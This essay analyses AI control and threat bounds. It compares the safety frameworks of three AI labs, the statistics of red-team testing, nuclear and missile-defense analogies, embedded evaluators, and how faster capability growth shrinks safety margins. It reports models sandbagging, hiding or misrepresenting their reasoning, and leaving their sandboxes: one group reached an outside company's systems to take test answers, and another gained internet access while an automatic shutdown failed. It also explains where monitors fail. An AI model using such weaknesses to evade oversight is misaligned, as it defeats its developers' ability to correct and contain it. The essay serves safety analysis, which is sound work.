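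The August report covered Model 2, an unreleased system that staff used heavily. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The measures that still worked gave different impressions. According to thezvi, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month's normal progress on a general index of ability. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

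The risk labels are coarse. On June 25, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, changing "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Seven weeks later, the company returned to "low" in a report that covered the same model. Neither label has a published probability, so readers cannot tell how much the risk changed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards on platforms where contractors rate answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it still changed its February rating for weapons risk from "very low" to "low", reasoning that other problems of this kind had become more likely. A safety argument can therefore fail even if the developer has judged the model's abilities correctly, because the developer may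 be wrong about which safeguards are switched on.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's framework requires the company to take a given step if a model reaches a given capability level. The framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

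A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft during development and have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. The Critical threshold covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A Critical model requires safeguards even during development, but OpenAI has not specified them and must "halt further development" until it does.

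OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for self-improvement partly by speed. A model crosses it if it produces a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. An outsider with the right data could check this, but a developer that waited for the evidence would already have had months of the acceleration it feared. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, the arrival of an AI research scientist with superhuman ability.

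The rules deal less directly with a model that is itself the adversary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI does list a report on such safeguards as a possible response when a model crosses any threshold. It also studies models' ability to undermine safeguards, but treats this as a research topic and has set no High or Critical level for it.

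In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Anthropic had faced similar doubt about Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold. When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on whether the developer must show that a model is dangerous or that it is not.

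### How the three schemes compare

Nuclear security and cryptography suggested four tests for a bound: whether the defender has stated it, measured the adversary against it, left a margin, and planned for what to do if the adversary exceeds it. All three companies pass some of these tests, but none passes all four for a scheming model.

| Test | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
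| Stated | Yes, but vaguely for stealth | Described in words, with no cutoff for the ability to hide goals | Yes for three categories, but not for undermining safeguards |
| Measured | Early-warning tests, with no published test for stealth | Extensive tests, many of them now too easy | Tests for the three categories |
| Margin | Alert thresholds for the critical levels only | "Unclear" for Opus 4.6 | High comes before Critical, with no stated distance between them |
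| Plan | Reassess, and add safeguards if needed | Improve tests and safeguards over time | Halt development until safeguards are specified |

The companies state their bounds most precisely for abilities such as speeding up research, which they can partly measure from their own progress. The bound on a model's ability to evade oversight matters most for AI control, but it is the vaguest in all three schemes. Anthropic has published the most evidence about that ability, although it has not set a cutoff. OpenAI has the firmest plan because "halt" is a clear instruction, but halting only gives the company time to find a remedy.

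Google DeepMind is the most explicit about keeping a margin, which it calls a safety buffer. It sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it can lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. But it defines these thresholds only for its critical levels, which do not include the stealth level.

A precise bound is of limited use without a margin. Under the rules that Anthropic adopted in July 2026, one threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. In August the company told the public that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of its report, and that METR calculated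 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. That figure is 1.5 percent below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the evidence showed the company had crossed it. Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

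### When a model can do more than its tests show

A developer can only measure what a model does in a test, which may be well below what it is able to do. The simplest cause is that the testers have not found the best way to use the model. In one test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of software run faster and treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work. The model fell short of that threshold with the standard tools, but a new set of supporting tools more than doubled its result, to 427-fold.

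Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company did in its tests, so it calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does in that area. This expectation is reasonable for outsiders, but the company's own engineers will also find better ways to use the model after the assessment.

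A safety margin has to cover both the ability a model gains before its next assessment and any ability the last test missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 100 points and a model scores 80. If the company expects better tools and training to add 10 points before the next assessment, the model seems safe. But if the test also understated the model's ability by 15 points, the model will be at 105 by then.

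A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic considers this unlikely in mathematics and programming, because it trains its models intensively to do well at such tasks. It does not train them to do well at sabotage, so it finds sandbagging harder to rule out in sabotage tests, which matter most for AI control.

Anthropic still did not expect Opus 4.6 to sandbag on those tests, citing Claim 1, that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. This makes the argument partly circular. The company trusted its assessment of the model's goals because the model seemed unable to deceive it, and it trusted the evidence of that inability partly because the model seemed to have no reason to deceive it. Claim 1 has separate support from the company's experience with training. But an argument about capability should hold regardless of the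 model's goals, and this one assumes that the model was willing to show its abilities.

OpenAI's framework offers two responses to sandbagging: find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume the model has the highest ability it might plausibly have. The second response does not require the developer to trust the model, but it will sometimes lead the developer to restrict or delay a model that was in fact below the threshold.

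## What tests against a red team can show

A developer that cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to show that its safeguards would stop the model from using it. A scheming model won't attack on request, so the developer has a red team attack instead and counts how often it succeeds. Missile defense and nuclear security have long relied on similar tests, with target missiles and mock terrorists. In all three fields, the step from "the red team failed" to "the adversary would fail" depends on four premises:

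1. **Ability:** the red team is at least as capable as the adversary.
2. **Effort:** the red team tries as hard as the adversary would.
3. **Conditions:** the test matches the circumstances of a real attack.
4. **Time:** nothing important has changed since the test.

All four have to be true. A developer who is 90 percent sure of each, for independent reasons, should be only about 66 percent sure that all four are true. If one is false, the adversary may still fail, but the test is no longer a good reason to expect that.

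A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If even a weak, half-hearted red team gets through, a strong, determined adversary probably would too, unless the test was easier than a real attack or the defender has since fixed the flaw. Red teams are therefore better at finding faults than at showing that none are left.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a defense fails against a fraction p of attacks. The chance that it survives n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

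(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

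The trials have to be independent. If a red team tries 30 attacks and repeats each one ten times with trivial changes, its 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, which would support a limit no lower than 10 percent.

The rule also assumes that real attacks come from the same mix as the test attacks. A factory that tests light bulbs can count on this, because the bulbs it sells come off the same line as the ones it tests, but an adversary can choose which attack to use. Suppose a defense stops every kind of attack except one, which always works, and the testers happen on that kind once in 1,000 trials on average. A run of 300 trials has a 74 percent chance of missing it. The testers would then correctly report a failure rate below 1 percent, since the true rate for their mix is 0.1 percent. But an adversary who knew which attack worked would use it and succeed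 every time.

With 3,000 trials, the testers would have a 95 percent chance of finding that attack, but they could still miss a rarer one. Having them search for the weakest point is usually better than sampling attacks at random. But no formula converts a search that finds nothing into a limit on the failure rate, because the result depends on how good the testers were and how hard they looked.

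The 3/n rule is more useful against an adversary who can't tell good attacks from bad ones. An adversary with one chance, no rehearsal and little knowledge of the defense might choose an attack almost at random. This is one benefit of keeping the details of a defense secret.

### Twenty intercept tests in 25 years

The American Physical Society panel counted 20 intercept tests of Ground-based Midcourse Defense since 1999, of which 11 destroyed the target. That is a success rate of 55 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 32 to 77 percent. If operators fired four interceptors at one warhead and the shots failed independently, the chance of at least one hit would be between 78 and 99.7 percent. Even this range is optimistic, because the interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle with different success rates, and the Missile Defense Agency has tested firing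 more than one interceptor at a target only once, with two interceptors.

The tests were also much easier than a real attack would be. The Pentagon has consistently rated them low in operational realism. Only two used a simulated warhead from a missile of intercontinental range, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. In every successful test, the agency timed the attempt so that sunlight made the target stand out from the darkness behind it, an advantage the defense would lack if an enemy attacked at night.

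The tests differ most clearly from a real attack in their decoys. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to look for the difference. An attacker would try to make the decoys and the warhead look alike. The 11 hits therefore come from a mix of attacks that a competent enemy would avoid, and more tests of the same kind would have the same flaw.

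Scripted tests are still a sensible way to find out whether an interceptor can hit anything at all. The nine misses are informative because they happened under favorable conditions. The agency had also installed most of its interceptors before one of the same design had passed an intercept test.

The Missile Defense Agency defends its testing partly on practical grounds. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency and the Pentagon's testing office say that testing faster would require more trained staff and more test facilities. Safety rules also prevent the agency from firing targets along the full paths that enemy missiles would take. At the current price, 300 tests would cost $60 billion to $90 billion, and at the current pace of 20 tests in 25 years, they would take 375 years. These constraints are real, but the pace is slow even for an expensive weapon. The United States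 tested its Trident II submarine missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still tests it about five times a year.

The agency also argues that testing discourages other countries from acquiring missiles by "sending a credible message to the international community". A test may well have that effect, but only if it succeeds, so the agency has a reason to avoid hard tests. The American Physical Society panel concluded that the value placed on success discourages more frequent and more demanding tests.

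Computer simulations are supposed to cover what live tests cannot. According to the panel, the agency routinely assumed in its simulations that the system would perform well, and it built its models of enemy missiles in-house, without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon's testing office judged the simulations insufficient for estimating the system's effectiveness. The office does say that, with all its planned sensors available, the system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The record supports that claim better than a general promise to protect the country, because the claim applies only to small attacks by attackers with limited skill.

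The Navy's SM-3, which some planners want as a second layer, has even less evidence behind it. In November 2020, an SM-3 destroyed an intercontinental-range target under highly favorable conditions. One hit in one trial is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as low as 5 percent.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators test plants against human adversaries, which allows more surprise. At least once every three years, the guards at each American plant must defend it in a "force-on-force" exercise. A mock adversary force tries to reach the plant's most protected area and simulate damage to a target set, a group of safety components whose loss could release radiation. According to the Congressional Research Service, both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and wear sensors that register hits. They simulate using explosives and breaching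 barriers. A separate squad of guards continues to protect the plant against real attackers. The exercises last several days and include multiple scenarios, which the defenders do not know in advance.

In 2012 the NRC carried out 23 of these inspections, at 22 power plants and one fuel facility. Eleven found deficiencies, most of low significance. In one exercise the attackers simulated damage to a complete target set, which means the plant lost. One loss in 23 is about 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19 percent. These numbers understate how well the program works as a way of finding faults. A plant that loses a target set has to add protection, such as extra patrols, until it has a permanent solution. It usually adds this protection before the inspectors leave the area.

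The defenders know to within several hours when the attack will come. Some notice is hard to avoid, because armed guards are protecting the same site and the exercise has to be safe. But a real attacker could pick any hour of the year. In 2007, videos showed inattentive guards, some of them asleep, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC confirmed that this had happened several times, but concluded that the plant's security had not become significantly worse. An announced exercise would be unlikely to expose such a problem, because guards who expect an attack have a strong reason to stay awake.

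The attackers may also have mixed motives. In 2004 the industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded many American nuclear plants, to manage the mock adversary force. GAO told Congress that this raised questions about the force's independence, and noted that the company had faced accusations of cheating in earlier exercises. Congress then required the NRC to limit conflicts of interest, and in its report for 2012 the NRC judged the force credible and well trained. The NRC bars members of the force from attacking their own plants, which removes the most direct conflict, but they still come from plants that will face the same kind of test. The NRC's plan to have plants lead their own mock attacks by 2028 would make it harder to verify how hard the attackers try.

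Outsiders can't easily check the results. A staff proposal to publish more about security inspections failed in January 2009, when the NRC's commissioners split 2–2. The NRC announces only whether any violations were of low significance or more serious.

### Who can stand in for a scheming model

In a mock attack on a power plant, both sides are human, so the attackers can be about as skilled as the people they represent. AI developers may not be able to arrange this, because human testers may be worse than the model at the technical work an attack would require. That gap will probably widen as models improve.

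The developer could instead have the model play the attacker, which would match its ability exactly. But a scheming model would have a reason to hold back, because a weak attack would make the safeguards look strong. Human testers will probably try hard but may lack the model's ability. An older model that the developer trusts more might make an honest effort, but it would usually be less capable.

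Developers can partly make up for weaker testers by giving them advantages that the real model would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, extra time and AI tools. Officials who write a design basis threat do something similar when they raise the attacker's assumed abilities to allow for gaps in intelligence about real attackers. If testers with these advantages still can't defeat the safeguards, the safeguards should also hold against a model somewhat more able than the testers, though nobody has a reliable way to measure how much more able.

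A model's ability to recognize tests undermines tests of good behavior. It matters less in a red-team test, because the developer has told the model to attack and only needs it to try. But a model that can tell tests from real work could still wait to attack until the safeguards are weaker than they were in the test. The nuclear exercises have the same flaw, since the defenders are most alert when the inspectors are there.

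Many tests also leave out much of the setting in which a model would do harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, when the company starts using the model internally. They may also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a related point from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that better software for connecting a model to its tools could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

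A test result can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same, and models are changing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. A nuclear plant can go three years between exercises, but if a red-team result would have stayed valid for a year at the old pace, it would last about six months at double the pace, and between four and nine months across METR's range.

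An AI developer also has a conflict of interest, because it designs the safeguards, chooses the red team, and decides whether the result is good enough to release a product it wants to sell. The Missile Defense Agency has a similar conflict, but a separate Pentagon office judges its tests.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

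METR's previous review had weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A longer METR assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows what deeper access can achieve and where it still falls short. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on tests, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

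Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed. Readers therefore have an outsider's judgment, which is better than the company's word alone, but they cannot check the reasoning behind it.

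Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

It is also unsettled who should pay evaluators. In September Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. By December 15, Anthropic plans to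 propose ways for governments to support such evaluators.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of that pledge.

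The published terms support his view. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can study a handful of models, their written reasoning and some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior for six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce isn't taking payment and can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

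Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. Apollo Research considers it important to assess such models before the public can use them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

Apollo Research has the assignment closest to AI control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only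 after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

On December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so. If so, a lack of alarming findings would be weak evidence that OpenAI's models are safe.

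## What happens when models pass the bound

A test result covers models only up to a certain ability, and developers keep building more capable ones. How long a threat bound lasts depends on the margin M, the distance between the strongest model now expected and the bound, and on the rate g at which ability grows:

T = M / g

Using the formula requires a scale for ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a margin of 10 points lasts about nine months. If the rate doubles, the margin lasts a little over four months.

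The margin shrinks in steps because models improve one release at a time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. A five-point gain uses up half of a 10-point margin in a single release, so a developer with a narrow margin could pass its bound without ever having seen a model close to it.

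### A faster pace

Progress has probably sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR's estimate that the company's pace has about doubled uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

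| Growth relative to 14 points a year | Where the multiple comes from | How long a 10-point margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 | 8.6 months |
| 1.1 | METR's lowest estimate | 7.8 months |
| 1.4 | METR, with all developers included | 6.1 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 4.5 months |
| 2.9 | METR's highest estimate | 3.0 months |

These durations are only illustrations. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Epoch AI's trend already includes part of the faster period.

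Assuming a steady g may also be too optimistic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If better models speed up work on their successors, g rises. Suppose g starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year. A 10-point margin then lasts seven months instead of nine, and a 28-point margin lasts 15 months instead of two years, so widening the margin adds less time than the simple formula suggests.

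The index does not measure the ability to defeat safeguards. A model could gain ten points by improving at mathematics and be no harder to contain, while a model that gained only two could become able to deceive its monitors. A particular ability can also improve suddenly. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The tests had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that network, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

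OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability, so a developer can't tell from it how much margin remains.

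### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

OpenAI found out in the second half of 2026 what it is like to run out of margin.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Models in an internal security test reach the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
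| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 20 | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses again |
| October 1 | The second pause ends |
| November 18 | OpenAI describes the safeguards now in force |

The July test measured how well models could attack software, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. The models left their isolated environment, reached Hugging Face's live systems and took solutions to the test from a database there. OpenAI says they were trying to score well on the test, which falls short of scheming.

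OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with possible access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. When it found that Astra might be Critical, it paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this was the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

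OpenAI's written plan was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, some Astra training continued under the new controls, and the large run restarted four days before the company publicly confirmed the Critical rating. These actions are consistent with the plan if the safeguards were adequate by then, but OpenAI wrote the new requirements and decided for itself when it had met them.

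The next breach came 23 days after the restart, when a research model that was supposed to work without live internet access gained it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

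### What the incidents revealed about the old bound

The July incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, one level below where its rules require safeguards against severe harm during development. Sol still took part in a serious breach, although the research prototype was also involved and Sol might not have managed it alone.

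OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the models could get past the isolation but not the company's best defenses, which it had switched off for the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

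The lesson of September was more precise because OpenAI had written down its assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as having assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model reached the internet and monitoring detected it, so OpenAI could see that the first assumption had failed and the second had held.

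Eight days after the breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models continues. The company said it was still working toward full safety cases and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability makes a model's behavior more complex.

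### From ability to inclination

OpenAI could no longer base its case on Astra's lack of ability, so it relied on the model's safeguards and conduct instead. It based a new test on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

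The result is encouraging because it means a more capable model can also be better behaved. Campus Technology describes a similar contrast at Anthropic, where an older Claude model kept attacking a system after recognizing that it was probably real, while a newer research model stopped. But Astra might have recognized the decoys, and by the 3/n rule, even 100 independent tests with no attempts would leave an attempt rate of 3 percent plausible.

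OpenAI accepts that the safeguards around Astra "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. By that account, a developer whose models have passed the bound needs alignment more than before, and a failure of alignment would also do more harm.

### The cost of watching everything

OpenAI's new monitors start with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine what the model did and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

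The company estimated in August that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models themselves. A developer with a fixed supply of computing power would have to cut its models' work by about a sixth to make room for it. The defender spends about 20 cents for every $1 of computing by the potential adversary, which looks cheap beside missile defense and is far below the ratio of 1 that Nitze set as the limit. But the estimate covers only running the monitors, and it would rise if stronger models needed larger monitors or repeated checks.

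Delay is the other major drawback. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later held back models including GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safeguards also sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems.

An AI developer can pause development of its own models, at least, while it repairs its defenses, but a missile defender can't count on its adversary to do the same. The pause itself gains little time. At 14 points a year, the three weeks between the first Astra warning and the restart of the large run correspond to 0.8 points of progress, or 1.6 at twice the pace. A pause is useful mainly because it allows repairs, and the September breach showed that the summer's repairs were incomplete.

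By November OpenAI had changed much of what had failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage, and that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The most advanced research models also stop if that system becomes unavailable. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to detect a problem. If detection still takes 15 minutes, a faster and more capable model can do more in that time than its predecessor could.

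### Gradual and sudden failure

Safeguards for AI could weaken gradually against stronger models or fail completely, just as some ciphers weaken gradually against stronger attackers and others fail completely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests gradual weakening. One model reviewed another's actions and tried to tell whether the other was pursuing a second task besides its assigned one. Its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. If safeguards do weaken gradually, a developer could use a stronger monitor for a stronger model, much as a cryptographer uses a longer key against a faster computer.

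A monitor that loses accuracy gradually can appear to fail suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 50 actions and the monitor has the same independent chance of catching each one. If that chance is 20 percent, the whole attack goes unnoticed about once in 70,000 attempts. At 5 percent, it goes unnoticed about 8 percent of the time, and at 1 percent, about 60 percent. A developer that tracked only how many complete attacks got through would see almost no change for a long time and then a rapid one. Tracking the monitor's accuracy on single actions would give an earlier warning.

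Deception could cause a more abrupt failure. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026), one researcher predicts that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing safety schemes will then "go out the window". This would be a common-mode failure, because tests of a model's goals, reviews of its written reasoning and red teams made of copies of the model all depend on the model being unable or unwilling to fool the people who read the results.

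Unnamed sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models already sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it. OpenAI's monitors are partly protected against this because they also examine internal activity and actions. But the investigators look at what the detectors pass on, so the stages are not fully independent.

### Whether anyone would notice

In September, OpenAI's monitors noticed an open violation within minutes, but it can take much longer to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Almost four months after July 15, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models of that date were still below the early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. If ability grew by 28 points a year, it would have grown by nearly nine points in that time, which is most of a 10-point margin.

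The breaches developers have found are probably weak evidence of how well they would detect a scheming model. Campus Technology reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, found no evidence of models pursuing goals of their own. Even so, Anthropic was slow to notice its incidents, and a scheming model would be harder to catch.

OpenAI's stated goal is for future models to be so well aligned that its monitoring never triggers. But monitoring would also never trigger if a model had learned to defeat it. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to plant misbehavior and check that the monitor finds it. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions. Such tests can reveal a broken monitor, but they may miss one that fails only against a kind of misbehavior nobody thought to plant.

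### Models guarding other models

The margin lasts longer if the safeguards improve too. Let d be the rate at which they raise the level of ability they can withstand:

T = M / (g − d)

If safeguards start with a 10-point margin over models and gain 10 points a year while models gain 14, the bound lasts two and a half years. It would last about nine months if safeguards didn't improve. If safeguards improve at least as fast as models, models never pass the bound.

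OpenAI expects its monitoring, alignment and security measures to scale with its models' ability because models will "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". The company already has teams of models try to escape from its isolated environments or reach the internet, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. Using models for defense is the most promising answer to growth in their ability, because human staff cannot double their skill or working hours every year.

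The models doing the defending may also be untrusted. If the defender and the potential attacker come from similar training, both could have the same hidden goals, and adding more defenders would provide little protection. A scheming model could also keep quiet about a weakness it had found, as it could on a red team. An engineer can confirm a reported flaw no matter who found it, but a report that there are no flaws is much harder to verify.

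If the developer used an older, more trusted model as the monitor, the monitor would trail the newest model by however much models improve in the time it takes to establish trust. If that takes six months, the monitor would be 7 points behind when models improve by 14 points a year, and 14 points behind when they improve twice as fast. Since a monitor's accuracy depends on its strength relative to the model it watches, faster progress would weaken this arrangement even if each monitor were better than the last. The developer would have to establish trust faster or accept monitors it trusts less.

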